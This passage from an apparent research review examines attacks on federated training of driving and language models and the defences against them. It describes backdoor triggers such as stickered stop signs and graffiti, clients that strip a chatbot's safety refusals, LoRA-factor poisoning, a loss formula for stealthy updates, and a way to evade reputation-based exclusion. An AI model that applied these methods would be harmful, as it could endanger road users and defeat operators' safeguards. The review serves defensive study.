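Reputation scores have weaknesses even when participants can't change identities. An attacker can behave well for months before attacking, and an honest car from an unusual region may earn a bad score. Deciding how much to trust newcomers is also difficult. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026), designed for open networks in which anyone can create identities, starts each newcomer at a score of 0.5 and lets it gain influence only through useful contributions. But a thousand newcomers with little influence each can still have significant influence together, so the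 system should limit how many can join.

Tests with hospitals instead of cars show why a system should stop fake clients from joining. In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026), three defences failed once fake clients made up half of the participants. Another defence, which looks for identical updates, ignored the fakes even when they were 60% of the total, but it stopped working when each fake client added random noise to its update.

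### What remote attestation adds

Remote attestation lets the server check what software a car is running, which the car's identity does not show. A protected area in the car's processor measures the program and signs the result with a key that ordinary software cannot read. *Voltran* (2024) explains that, on Intel processors, a remote party can check which program is running, that nobody has altered it, and that it runs inside the protected area. A modified training program installed by the car's owner would fail this check.

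The measurement usually happens when the program starts, so an attacker who hijacks it later can escape notice. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes Sentinel, a system that extends the check to the training itself. Sentinel adds monitoring code to the training program. As the program runs, a recorder in the protected area logs the order in which the program's parts execute and watches important variables such as the weights, the error and the learning rate. The car signs this log together with its update and the round's challenge. The server compares the log with the expected sequence and discards the update if, for example, the weights changed when no training step should have changed them.

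Zhang and colleagues measured Sentinel's overhead on Raspberry Pi boards with small image and text networks. Training took roughly 9 to 20% longer and needed less than 1% more memory, and the server could check a log in under 7 milliseconds. In a simulation with 100 clients, Sentinel blocked every backdoor attack tested. But all of these attacks interfered with the running program, which is what Sentinel monitors.

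This would be harder for a driving language model. For an image network, the log grew from 29 to 119 kilobytes as the number of training examples rose from 64 to 256, and deeper models produce longer logs. Sentinel also records events on an ordinary processor, whereas a car would train a language model on a graphics processor. Guo and colleagues note that NVIDIA's H100 graphics processor can protect its own memory and attest to it, but the H100 is a data-centre chip.

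Attestation also relies on hardware inside the vehicle, which the attacker may own. Sentinel does not directly defend against physical attacks, and it trusts some of the most privileged software on the device. An owner with time, tools and a spare computer from a scrapyard may be able to compromise both the hardware and that software.

Even a sound computer can receive false data from the rest of the car. Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026) describes seven flaws in CAN XL, a new standard for the network that connects a car's computers. An attacker who controls one computer on that network can intercept and replace messages from others. If the training program read the car's speed or steering angle from the replaced messages, it would train on false values, and its attestation would still be correct. CAN XL is not yet common in production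 cars, and the researchers have proposed changes to it.

### Proving that the training was done correctly

Guo and colleagues see another weakness in ordinary attestation. The hardware often certifies a second key, which protects the connection to the server and is stored in the processor's protected memory. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to leak secrets from such memory. An attacker who obtains this key can send any update over a connection that the server still treats as trusted.

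ExclaveFL therefore has the hardware sign a record of every step instead of certifying a connection. Each record contains hashes (digital fingerprints) of the input data, the program that processed it and the result. An auditor joins the records into a chain. The hash of the model that the server sent must match that of the model the client trained, and the hash of the client's update must match that of the update the server averaged. If someone alters an update in transit or skips a step, the hashes don't match or the chain doesn't have the expected structure.

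A client also commits to its dataset before training, so that later changes can be detected. This works better for a fixed dataset than for a car that records new clips every day, because the car would have to keep making new commitments.

The records reduced training speed by less than 12%. The prototype extends NVIDIA's federated-learning software and runs on AMD server processors, so ExclaveFL suits manufacturers and fleet operators as clients better than it suits single cars. Because the team could not change AMD's firmware, it used a software substitute for the signing hardware, which gives slightly weaker guarantees.

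Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle replace the trusted hardware. With such a proof, a vehicle can show the server that a calculation satisfies a stated condition without revealing the data. The proof might establish that an update stays below a size limit, or that it follows from a certain dataset by certain steps, but not that the dataset shows what really happened on the road. Andriambelo and Moradpoor, in *Enhancing Security and Privacy in Federated Learning for Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, propose these proofs for cars, but they claim too much when they say that the proofs prevent malicious participants from submitting false data.

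The other obstacle is the amount of computation. Guo and colleagues say that zero-knowledge proofs increase it by orders of magnitude. If a proof took a thousand times as long as the training, a car-sized computer would need about six hours for the clip that took 22 seconds in the earlier estimate. They also discuss "proof of learning", in which the client provides evidence that it did the training, but say that such methods are either far too slow or open to cheating.

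### What a shared ledger can and cannot prove

Many proposals for vehicles record updates on a blockchain, a ledger that several parties jointly keep so that none can rewrite it alone. *Enhancing Security in Parallel Federated Learning With Sharded Blockchain* (Tian, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives each training task its own chain. Cars send their models to nearby base stations, which pass them to a committee that tests each one. The base stations then combine the models and record the result on the chain. The design assumes that at most half the participants are malicious.

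The ledger proves who submitted what and when, and that nobody has changed the entry since, but it preserves poisoned updates too. Protection against poisoning comes from the committee's tests and the aggregation rule, which would work just as well on an ordinary server. Zhang's (2025) master's thesis, *AI-Driven Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Edge Devices*, reports that attack success in a simulation fell from 78.5% to 3.2%. The system combined a ledger with robust aggregation, so the result doesn't show that the ledger helped.

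Ledgers can even make new attacks possible. *Blockchain-empowered Federated Learning* (2024), a survey, finds that some designs became vulnerable to Sybil attacks because their developers had simplified the voting to make it faster. A ledger makes most sense when several manufacturers train together and none will trust another's server. A single manufacturer could get much the same record from a signed log that an outside auditor keeps.

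### False lessons from a sound car

Suppose an owner wants the fleet to ignore stop signs with a yellow sticker. Without changing the car's software, the owner puts stickers on a few signs along quiet roads and drives past them without stopping. The camera records the signs, and the car records its own path. From this data the approved program, working as designed, learns to drive past stickered stop signs without stopping.

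The owner's vehicle would pass every check in this section, because its certificate is genuine, the challenge is fresh, the software is the approved version and the training followed the agreed steps. The checks would still slow the attack, because the owner cannot write an update by hand and has to drive past a sign for every clip.

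## What can poisoned updates do to a federated language model?

Most evidence on the effects of poisoned updates comes from chatbots and text classifiers rather than vehicles, usually in simulations with six to fifteen clients. *FedGraph* (2026) calls the effect of backdoors on federated fine-tuning underexplored. Still, experiments so far show several kinds of harm, including a general loss of accuracy and a model that reveals other clients' data.

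### How one client can outweigh the others

Averaging offers some protection because it divides every update by the number of clients. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) showed that an attacker can cancel this division by multiplying its update before sending it. Suppose ten clients hold equal amounts of data, one of them wants to move a weight by +0.03, and the other nine send changes close to zero. If the attacker sends +0.03, the average moves by only about +0.003. If it sends +0.30, the average moves by about +0.03. The same multiplication works on all the weights at once, so the attacker can replace the shared model with one of its own, which is why the attack is called model replacement.

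The attack works best late in training, when honest clients have little left to learn and their updates are small. An attacker can wait for this stage because a federated model usually keeps training for as long as people use it.

The experiments used an image classifier and a next-word predictor, both far smaller than today's language models. One malicious client in one round was enough to make the shared model perform the backdoor task every time. In a word-prediction test with 80,000 clients, attackers who controlled the clients' training computers needed 8 clients to reach a 50% success rate, while attackers who could only falsify data needed 400.

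A backdoor's trigger can be an ordinary feature of the scene, such as a racing stripe that makes the model label a car as a bird. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also describe, but did not test, a backdoor that would make cars read a certain advertisement as a stop sign. An attacker without a backdoor would have to alter hundreds of billboards to get the same effect.

Model replacement relies on an update many times larger than normal, so a limit on update size makes it less effective. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes it as highly effective but less realistic than several clients adding a backdoor gradually over many rounds. It also notes that a backdoor from a single client may fade as later training overwrites it. Many of the experiments on large language models change the malicious client's training data rather than the size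 of its update.

### Teaching a chatbot not to refuse

In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) tried to stop a model from refusing harmful requests. They started from the version of Llama2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, that had no safety training. Ten clients held 500 examples each, and in each of 100 rounds the server drew three of them to train LoRA adapters. Seven honest clients used conversations from public chatbot datasets. The other three used harmful requests paired with answers that complied. Such examples are easy to get, because public safety datasets contain them and another language model can write more.

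The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model answered safely, according to an automated judge, and its helpfulness on a ten-point scale. The honest clients used LMSYS-Chat in one experiment and WildChat in the other, and the malicious clients used a public dataset in both.

| Stage | Safe answers, LMSYS-Chat | Helpfulness | Safe answers, WildChat | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
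| No attack | 66% | 4.19 | 43% | 4.75 |
| After the attack | 26% | 4.14 | 12% | 4.54 |
| Repair with an existing dataset | 44% | 4.11 | 18% | 4.85 |
| Repair with another model's examples | 84% | 4.23 | 82% | 4.33 |
| Repair with the attacked model's own examples | 73% | 3.73 | 58% | 4.39 |

When the malicious clients used examples written by a language model, the share of safe answers fell further, to 11% with LMSYS-Chat and 6% with WildChat. Helpfulness changed little, so a routine quality test would probably have missed the attack.

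Six existing defences barely helped, with none raising the judge's score by more than about 5 percentage points. Ye and colleagues argue that the honest and malicious clients were learning similar things, since both pushed the model towards answering fully. When the team compared the clients' updates, the malicious ones did not form a separate group. One defence excluded two honest clients. Later work is more promising. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) reports that a detector can recognise malicious clients from their LoRA updates alone.

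The set-up also made defence difficult. Three of the ten clients were malicious, and the server drew three clients per round, so the chance of drawing at least two malicious ones was 22 in 120, or 18%. Malicious clients were therefore in the majority in roughly 18 of the 100 rounds, and rules that need an honest majority were unreliable in those rounds. A 30% malicious share is far above the 0.1% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for data poisoning, although a flaw shared by a whole vehicle model line could produce it.

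### Repairing the model afterwards

The repair works without the server knowing which clients were malicious. After the last round, the server trains the averaged adapter for 500 more steps on 1,000 examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals and ordinary requests with helpful answers. The repair worked best with examples from another language model, which made the attacked model safer than the unattacked one. It also worked with 50 and 100 clients, again with 30% malicious. In those tests, the attack cut the share of safe answers from about 55% to roughly 10%, and the repair raised it to just over 80%.

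These scores are weaker evidence about the poison than they seem, because the repair trains the behaviour that the test measures. The repair raised safe answers from 43% to 75% even in an unattacked WildChat model. It also looked less effective on a cruder test that checks for set refusal phrases. Using the attacked model's own examples, it raised the WildChat model's score from 39% to only 52%, compared with 79% before the attack.

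The bigger limitation is that the server's operator has to know which behaviour to restore. Chatbot makers know that their model should refuse harmful requests. A carmaker could retrain a driving model to stop at crossings, but would have no reason to include stop signs with a yellow sticker in the training data.

Malicious clients can also make a federated model refuse to discuss a topic they choose, as *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes. When 20% of the clients were malicious, the model's helpfulness and general safety also tended to fall, because fewer good examples of either remained in the training. Training the model to refuse more would make little sense as a repair.

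### Attacks through a tiny part of the model

*PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2024) tested four chat models that, unlike Llama2-7B, already had safety training. This makes them closer to a driving model that has been trained to behave safely before it is installed in the car. The study simulated 15 clients, up to five of them malicious, and all 15 took part in every round. The malicious clients followed the normal training procedure but used harmful data.

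Before the attack, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 4% of harmful requests. Twenty rounds of LoRA training under attack raised that rate above 70% in most cases. Two tuning methods that train even fewer parameters, one of them as little as 0.001% of the model, typically raised it to between 40% and 60%. Freezing nearly all of a model's parameters therefore does little to protect its behaviour.

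A further test used Phi-3.5-Mini, a model with about 4 billion parameters, and 3 malicious clients out of 15. When the honest clients trained on medical questions, plain averaging produced a model that complied with 83.5% of harmful requests in one benchmark. Its accuracy on medical questions still rose from 56.9% to 64.5%, so the honest clients would have seen the improvement they wanted. Two of the four robust aggregation rules tested reduced harmful answers to 1% or less.

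When half of the honest clients switched to mathematics problems, all four rules failed, and at least 76% of answers were harmful. Li and colleagues blame the variety of the data, presumably because malicious updates stand out less among honest updates that already differ. Variety can't be the whole explanation, because one of the two successful rules also failed when every honest client had mathematics problems. It left the model worse than plain averaging did, with 85.5% of answers harmful instead of 49.5%. Cars driving in snow and desert resemble the mixed group more than the uniform one, so a defence that has passed only uniform tests gives a fleet's operator little assurance.

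The damage also persisted after the attack ended. In a shorter experiment, three malicious clients trained alongside nine honest ones for only the first few rounds. The rate of harmful answers had reached as much as 65% when the attackers left, and it hardly changed while the honest clients kept training. The warning that backdoors fade may still hold, because the honest clients were training on medical questions, which did little to correct the harmful answers. The yellow-sticker backdoor would persist in a fleet for the same reason if honest cars never passed one of the stickers.

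Clients with safety examples then took over training for the last few rounds, which brought harmful answers below 10%. This also reduced accuracy, with one model losing up to 3% on medical questions and 20% on mathematics.

### What checking LoRA factors can miss

LoRA has its own weakness, because many systems average and check the matrices B and A separately, although only their product changes the model. For example, if each matrix were a single number, one client might send B = 1 and A = 1, and another B = 3 and A = 3. Their products are 1 and 9, so the average of the clients' changes is 5. Averaging B and A separately gives 2 for each, so the server applies a change of 4 instead.

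For n clients with equal weight, the change applied is

(1/n Σ B_i)(1/n Σ A_j) = (1/n²) Σ Σ B_i A_j

The double sum pairs every client's B with every client's A. With ten clients it has 100 terms, and 90 of them combine matrices from two different clients. A malicious client's B therefore multiplies the A of every honest client, in combinations that nobody trained or tested.

The server should check the change in the product BA, because limiting B and A separately does not fix this problem. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) defines this change as the client's new BA minus the BA that the server sent out, with the result multiplied by a fixed scaling factor. If the server accepts any factor between 1 and 3, it accepts products between 1 and 9. Separate limits can also make it reject honest updates, because the pairs (2, 2) and (−2, −2)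 look like opposites but have the same product, and averaging their factors gives zero.

In *Low Rank Comes with Low Security*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026) exploit this gap with an attack they call gradient assembly poisoning. Each matrix stays within the server's expected range, while the matrices' combined effect builds up over the rounds. They tested the attack with ten clients, two of them malicious and working independently. In the table, BLEU measures how closely answers match the wording of reference answers, where 1 is a perfect match. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so lower is better. The last column gives the share of answers with openly malicious content.

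| Model | BLEU, clean → attacked | Perplexity, clean → attacked | Malicious answers, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.80 → 0.71 | 14.9 → 30.4 | 1.4% → 6.6% |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.77 → 0.83 | 21.6 → 33.7 | 0.4% → 3.7% |
| LLaMA-33B | 0.81 → 0.81 | 18.0 → 38.0 | 3.1% → 5.1% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 0.76 → 0.57 | 21.3 → 70.1 | 0.3% → 5.6% |
| GPT-2 | 0.69 → 0.66 | 5.9 → 5.2 | 0.0% → 0.7% |

The attack affected the models unevenly. It badly degraded ChatGLM-6B, but LLaMA-13B's BLEU score rose, although the paper's introduction says it fell. The headline increase of over 800% in errors refers to one group of topics in LLaMA-7B, where the rate rose from 0.8% to 7.6%. An error rate of several per cent would be intolerable in a driving model, but the experiment shows a broad decline in quality more clearly than it shows precise control over the model's behaviour.

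The gap also looks fixable. Dong and colleagues accept that a server could check the product, and say that existing systems don't do so in order to keep the processing simple. For the earlier example of a 4096 by 4096 matrix, computing a rank-16 adapter's product takes about 270 million multiplications, which is trivial for a server. The server would also have to average the products themselves, or at least check the final one.

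Averaging the products makes the release larger. Combining ten rank-16 adapters can give a correction of rank 160, which would increase the 34-megabyte adapter from the earlier example to about 340 megabytes. A simpler option is for all clients to share one fixed A and train only B. The average of the products then equals the average B times A, but this gives the clients less flexibility in what they can learn.

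### Malicious updates that resemble honest ones

Even a correctly calculated product can be malicious without looking unusual. Many defences measure how far an update lies from the others or whether it points in a different direction. Two related studies used graph-based models to learn the patterns that honest updates share, then produced malicious updates with the same general statistics.

*Graph Representation-based Model Poisoning on Federated Large Language Models* (Cai, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested a poisoning attack on DistilBERT, a small language model, as it was trained to sort news articles by topic. Two of the six clients were malicious. The attack succeeded 60% of the time, and a server that compared the directions of the updates did not detect it. *Graph Representation Learning Augmented Model Manipulation on Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026)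 extended the approach to the larger models Pythia and Qwen2.5. The attack reduced the shared model's accuracy by up to 26% and the average accuracy of the clients' own models by up to 22%.

These attackers could observe the updates of some honest clients, which a car's owner usually couldn't do. If each car encrypts its update for the server, another car's owner can't read it, but a corrupt edge node or someone who has broken into many cars might be able to. The studies measured how well the models classified text, so they don't show whether such an attack could produce a specific dangerous action.

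### Making the model reveal other clients' data

Poisoned updates can also expose clients' private data. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) describes an attack in which one malicious client makes the shared model reveal secrets from other clients' training data without having seen them. In the experiments, ten clients trained GPT-2 and Llama models for 80 rounds, some in full and others with LoRA. The malicious client targeted 100 secrets and recovered between 83% and 100% of them, depending on the model.

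A car's training data could contain home addresses or a passenger's requests. Keeping the recordings in the car does not prevent the attack from leaking this data, because the leak comes through the shared model. Every client receives that model, so the attacker does not need access to the server or to any other client's update.

### Does a large fleet dilute the poison?

If all updates are of ordinary size, one malicious car contributes a tenth of the average in a round of ten cars and a thousandth in a round of a thousand, so the share of malicious cars in a round matters more than the number of cars. The attack by Ye and colleagues worked about as well with 100 clients as with 10 because 30% of the clients were malicious in both cases.

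General damage can grow slowly with the share of attackers. In *FedLNS* (2026), raising that share from 0 to 40% increased a small GPT model's perplexity by 28% under plain averaging. However, the model was poor even with no attackers and the paper's own defence. Its perplexity was then about 1,250, roughly as if it were choosing between 1,250 equally likely words.

Backdoors can become much more effective as more clients hold poisoned data. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) trained two 7-billion-parameter models with ten clients. All the clients were honest, but some had unknowingly collected poisoned data. The backdoor worked less than 1% of the time when it was in a tenth of one client's examples, but more than 60% of the time when four clients had that share of poisoned examples.

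Spreading the poisoned examples across all clients made the attack more effective. With 2% of each client's examples poisoned, the backdoor worked more than 70% of the time, although the total amount of poison was half that in the test with four affected clients. Zhao and colleagues explain that the small changes all push the model in the same direction and add up. A fleet could face this attack if all its cars used the same outside model to write explanations for their clips. Someone who corrupted that model would poison a little of every car's data, so no car would stand out.

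One malicious client in ten can therefore have almost no effect, as with this backdoor, or almost fully succeed, as in the privacy attack, where all of that client's data was poisoned. Dilution depends on the attacker's goal and how much of the training counteracts the attack.

Research on centralised training gives another reason not to rely on size. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, planting a backdoor that made them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not, even though the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

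Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave a similar result. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attacker needed. If a fleet worked the same way, a fleet of a million cars would be no safer than one of a thousand, and the attacker would have more cars to target.

The count of poisoned examples does not carry over directly to averaged updates. Central training changes a single copy of the weights, so each poisoned example builds on the earlier ones. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data. In a federated round, each car trains its own copy, and the server then divides the resulting change by the number of cars. Adding more poisoned examples to one car soon stops helping the attacker, because once that car's copy has learned the backdoor, little error is left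 to correct. The next round starts from the diluted result, and that car may not take part.

Many poisoned clips would also never be used in training. Suppose a fleet has 10,000 cars, the server draws 10 per round for 100 rounds, and 250 clips are poisoned. A given car has about a 10% chance of being drawn at least once. Training would therefore use about 25 of the clips if each is in a different car, but if all 250 are in one car, there is about a 90% chance that it would use none. Clean rounds in between may weaken the backdoor further, since Souly and colleagues found that continued clean training slowly did so in centralized training. It is still unknown how many poisoned clips a real fleet could absorb.

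The finding applies more directly where training is still centralized. This is true of the base model, which its maker may have trained on text and images from the public web, and of a manufacturer that pools its cars' recordings and trains on them as a single client. A few hundred poisoned clips might be enough to plant a backdoor in that manufacturer's own copy of the model, however many clean clips it also trains on. If six manufacturers train together with equal weight, the server then divides the poisoned change by six, not by the number of cars.

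## What have poisoning experiments on driving models found?

Some researchers have poisoned the federated training of small driving networks that classify images or predict a path. Others have planted backdoors in driving language models by poisoning an ordinary training set. None of the experiments below poisons a driving language model through federated training.

### Traffic lights

Mia and Amini (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Secure Federated Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Applications*, trained a small image network to classify traffic lights as red, yellow or green. They split a public set of traffic-light images among 20 simulated clients in a non-IID way, made five of the clients malicious and ran 200 rounds. They tested 14 ways of combining the clients' updates against seven attacks.

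Plain averaging reached 99.74% accuracy without an attack and stayed at about 98% or higher under six of the seven attacks, including one in which the malicious clients swapped their labels. It failed only against a scaling attack, which cut accuracy to 51.3%. This attack plants a backdoor and then enlarges the malicious updates, as in model replacement. With FLAME, a defence that groups similar updates, limits their size and adds noise, accuracy stayed above 99% throughout.

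Some defences did more harm than most of the attacks. FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients whose updates are too similar, scored 51.20% with no attack. Three scores recur in the results, 51.20%, 45.88% and 2.92%, and they add up to exactly 100%. They are probably the shares of the three colours among the test images, which would mean that each failed model gave the same answer for every light.

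If so, accuracy is a poor measure of safety here. The rarest colour, presumably yellow, would make up 2.92% of the images, so a model that misread every yellow light could still score 97%. Accuracy also doesn't measure how often the backdoor worked. A defence that scored 99% against the scaling attack may have blocked the backdoor, or it may have let it through without harming the model's general performance.

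### Wet roads labelled as dry

Liu and Papadimitratos (2025), at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, measured a targeted attack more directly in *DEFEND*. They simulated 100 cars, 30 of them malicious, with 20 taking part in each of 60 rounds. The cars trained networks to classify the friction, material or unevenness of a road from photographs that real vehicles had taken. The malicious cars changed one label to a safer one without altering the photographs. In the friction task, for example, they labelled every road covered in water as dry.

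Under plain averaging, the attack was much more successful than the overall accuracy suggests. With EfficientNet-B1, one of three networks tested, overall accuracy fell only from 86.1% to 80.5%. But the share of water-covered roads that the model recognised fell from 75.7% to 38.1%, and the share it classified as dry rose from 3.4% to 33.0%.

The table compares several defences' results on this task with their results in Mia and Amini's traffic-light test. The three road columns all show results under attack.

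| Rule | Lights: accuracy, no attack | Lights: accuracy, swapped labels | Roads: accuracy | Water recognised | Water read as dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 99.7% | 99.7% | 80.5% | 38.1% | 33.0% |
| Krum | 98.4% | 98.6% | 64.5% | 4.9% | 69.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 99.5% | 99.7% | 81.5% | 46.5% | 27.0% |
| Median | 99.2% | 99.4% | 82.5% | 53.9% | 22.2% |
| FoolsGold | 51.2% | 51.2% | 83.6% | 59.8% | 16.8% |
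| FLAME | 99.4% | 99.5% | 82.6% | 52.4% | 21.0% |
| DEFEND | not tested | not tested | 84.4% | 80.4% | 5.4% |

The road model performed far worse with Krum than with no defence. Krum keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. Cars that all change the same label produce similar updates, so Krum probably often selected one of theirs.

### How DEFEND excludes a car

DEFEND relies on the structure of a classifier. The last layer has one output neuron for each possible answer, such as "dry" or "ice", and changing water labels to dry mainly affects the weights that feed those two neurons. In each round, the server works through four steps:

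1. It adds up how much all the cars changed the weights of each output neuron, and takes the two neurons with the largest totals as the classes under attack.
2. It sorts the cars into two groups according to their changes to those weights. The sorting uses a Gaussian mixture model, a statistical method that estimates how likely each update is to belong to each group.
3. It discards the denser group, because poisoned updates tend to resemble one another more than honest ones do, and averages the rest.
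4. It tests the result on the two classes. If the new model does much worse than the previous one, the server keeps the previous one.

The server also keeps a rating for each car. A car starts at 0.80, gains 0.05 for each accepted update up to a maximum of 1.00, and loses 0.20 for each rejected one. The server excludes a car when its rating reaches zero, so a new car is excluded after four rejections in a row. This takes about 20 rounds if the server draws a fifth of the cars each round. An earlier scheme by the same pair, in *Safeguarding Federated Learning-based Road Condition Classification* (2025), counted how often each car sent poisoned updates. The server in that scheme also reported excluded cars to the authority that issues their certificates, which could then revoke the certificates.

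An attacker who knows these numbers can avoid exclusion. One rejected update lowers a car's rating by 0.20 and four accepted updates raise it by the same amount, so a car that poisons every fifth update can keep its rating. An honest car's rating gradually falls towards zero if the server wrongly rejects more than a fifth of its updates.

DEFEND also seems better suited to a mass compromise than to a few rogue owners. As Liu and Papadimitratos describe it, DEFEND always sorts updates into a good group and a bad one, so the server would discard honest updates in a round with no malicious cars. Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest an upper limit of 0.1% malicious participants for data poisoning. In a fleet at that limit, about 98% of 20-car rounds would have no malicious cars. Most of the others would have only one, and its update would have no similar updates to form a dense group with.

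### Does DEFEND hold up?

Across three networks and three tasks, models trained with DEFEND under attack recognised an average of 79.8% of the targeted class, compared with 77.2% for plain averaging without an attack. Liu and Papadimitratos conclude that DEFEND restores the performance of an attack-free system. In one of their experiments, however, DeiT-Tiny, a small transformer, classified road materials with an overall accuracy of 65.6% with DEFEND, compared with 80.3% without an attack.

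Their follow-up, *FedTrident*, weakens the claim further. Across the six networks it tests, recognition of the targeted class under DEFEND is 4.75 percentage points below the attack-free level. The shortfall comes mostly from networks the first study did not include. DenseNet-121, for instance, recognised 59.5% of water-covered roads under DEFEND, compared with 78.0% without an attack.

DEFEND also did worse when the attackers changed their target. They labelled water as wet for the first ten rounds and as dry for the other 50. With EfficientNet-B1, recognition of water under DEFEND was 69.6%, compared with 80.4% when the target stayed the same.

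FedTrident adds three measures. It compares the direction of the cars' changes as well as their size, it increases the penalty for consecutive rejections so that a new car is excluded after three, and it subtracts an excluded car's past contributions from the model. Average recognition rose to 81.1%, compared with 76.3% for plain averaging without an attack. Removing the poison alone would probably not raise recognition above that of an unattacked model, so FedTrident may also push the model towards the class it is protecting.

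Filtering each round's updates and also excluding cars that repeatedly sent bad ones raised recognition by 11.3 points compared with filtering alone. On a harder task, which combined friction, material and unevenness into 27 classes, the model classified about 10% of wet, muddy roads as dry, smooth asphalt with the best earlier defence, and 0.6% with FedTrident.

The results also depended on how the data was distributed and on the share of malicious cars. Under plain averaging, 18.5% of water-covered roads were classified as dry when every car's data came from the same mix, and 33.0% when the mix varied between cars. In a test with DeiT-Tiny, the misclassified share rose from 8.2% with no malicious cars to 47.1% when 40% were malicious. With FedTrident, it stayed below 6%.

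### Predicting the car's path

In a somewhat older paper, *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Garg, Jönsson and colleagues (2024) trained a small image network to predict 17 points along the path ahead. Of these experiments, theirs is the closest to a driving model that outputs a trajectory. They used about 80,000 photographs from the Zenseact Open Dataset, which Zenseact's cars recorded in 14 European countries. Four of the 40 simulated cars were malicious, and the server drew 10 cars in each of 30 rounds. Every car received 60 new images per round, because a real car may have to delete old recordings to make room.

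The team designed an attack called FLStealth. The malicious car first trains an honest model, θ_H. It then trains a second model, θ_B, to minimise

−κ ℓ(θ_B) + MSE(θ_H, θ_B)

Here ℓ is the error of the predicted path, and MSE is the average squared difference between the malicious model and the honest one. The first term rewards larger driving errors, and the second keeps the two models close. The constant κ, which was one billionth in the tests, sets the balance between the two terms.

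The table gives the model's error on test images, averaged over the last ten rounds and ten repetitions. Lower is better.

| Attack | No defence | Krum | Trimmed mean | Loss Defence | LossFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | 3.56 | 3.16 | 3.03 | 2.99 |
| Falsified paths | 7.92 | 3.38 | 4.02 | 3.07 | 3.04 |
| Training to increase the error | 250 | 3.52 | 7.55 | 3.10 | 3.03 |
| Shuffled weights | 4.40 | 3.46 | 3.18 | 4.44 | 3.01 |
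| FLStealth | 342 billion | 5.42 | 3.26 million | 3.03 | 3.09 |

Loss Defence removes the updates that perform worst on images held by the server. LossFusion runs Loss Defence alongside a similar rule that measures the error after averaging, and keeps the better of the two resulting models. Of the eight defences tested, only LossFusion kept the error near its normal level under every attack in the table.

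The enormous errors show that a defence failed, but they don't measure how dangerous the model became, since any usable test would catch a model with an error in the billions. Trimmed mean may have failed because of a few unlucky rounds. It drops the two largest and two smallest updates, so three or four malicious cars in the same round can overwhelm it. Each round has a 4% chance of including that many, so the chance of this happening at least once in 30 rounds is about 72%, and a single ruined run can dominate the average across runs.

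Garg and colleagues also made the tests easier for the defences. They gave the defences the total number of malicious cars, which a manufacturer wouldn't know, and divided the images among the cars at random, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

Their backdoor, the Off-Track Attack, is more worrying because it doesn't depend on making the model worse overall. The attacker pastes a red square into some training images and changes the paths paired with them, so that the car turns at the end, drives straight on or zigzags. The square's colour made no difference, but the attack weakened once the square shrank to about 5% of the image's height. Common defences were largely ineffective. The team added the square digitally, so the experiment doesn't show whether a real object beside the road would trigger the backdoor at different distances and in different light.

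### Why the studies disagree about the best defence

The share of malicious participants explains little of the disagreement between the traffic-light and road tests, because it was 25% in one and 30% in the other. Rounds with a malicious majority don't explain it either, because malicious cars would make up at least half of the 20 participants in only about 3% of road-test rounds, or roughly two in 60.

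Both studies used non-IID data, though the degree may have differed. In the FedTrident tests, uneven data made the attack on road friction more damaging. FoolsGold was the best of the older defences in the friction comparison but was useless on traffic lights, even without an attack. Uneven data probably doesn't explain this difference. FoolsGold penalises similar updates, so it may have penalised honest clients for learning the same easy distinction between red and green.

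The difficulty of the task probably matters more. A network can distinguish red lights from green ones almost perfectly, but even an unattacked model missed about a quarter of the water-covered roads. A minority of false labels has less effect when the correctly labeled examples are as clear as the traffic lights.

How well a defence works also depends on the type of attack, and the evidence for this is strongest because Garg and colleagues kept everything else the same. Loss Defence had the lowest error of all eight defences against FLStealth and the highest against shuffled weights, where it did slightly worse than no defence. Performance also varies with the network. On the road friction task under attack, FLAME's accuracy was 82.6% with EfficientNet-B1 and 57.5% with DeiT-Tiny. A manufacturer therefore can't choose a defence from these results without testing it on its own model against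 several attacks.

### Backdoors in driving language models

Experiments on driving language models use triggers that could plausibly appear on a street. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines graffiti in the image with a cross-language trigger in the text. With 2.5% of the training data poisoned, the attack on the DriveVLM-Large model succeeded 90% of the time on average. The false-positive rate was 0%, so ordinary test drives would probably not have revealed the backdoor.

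Graffiti disguises a trigger well because a person checking the training images would expect to see it in a city. The same is true of reflections, which *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025) discusses as triggers. A manufacturer could hardly delete every image with a reflection, since windscreens and wet roads often produce them.

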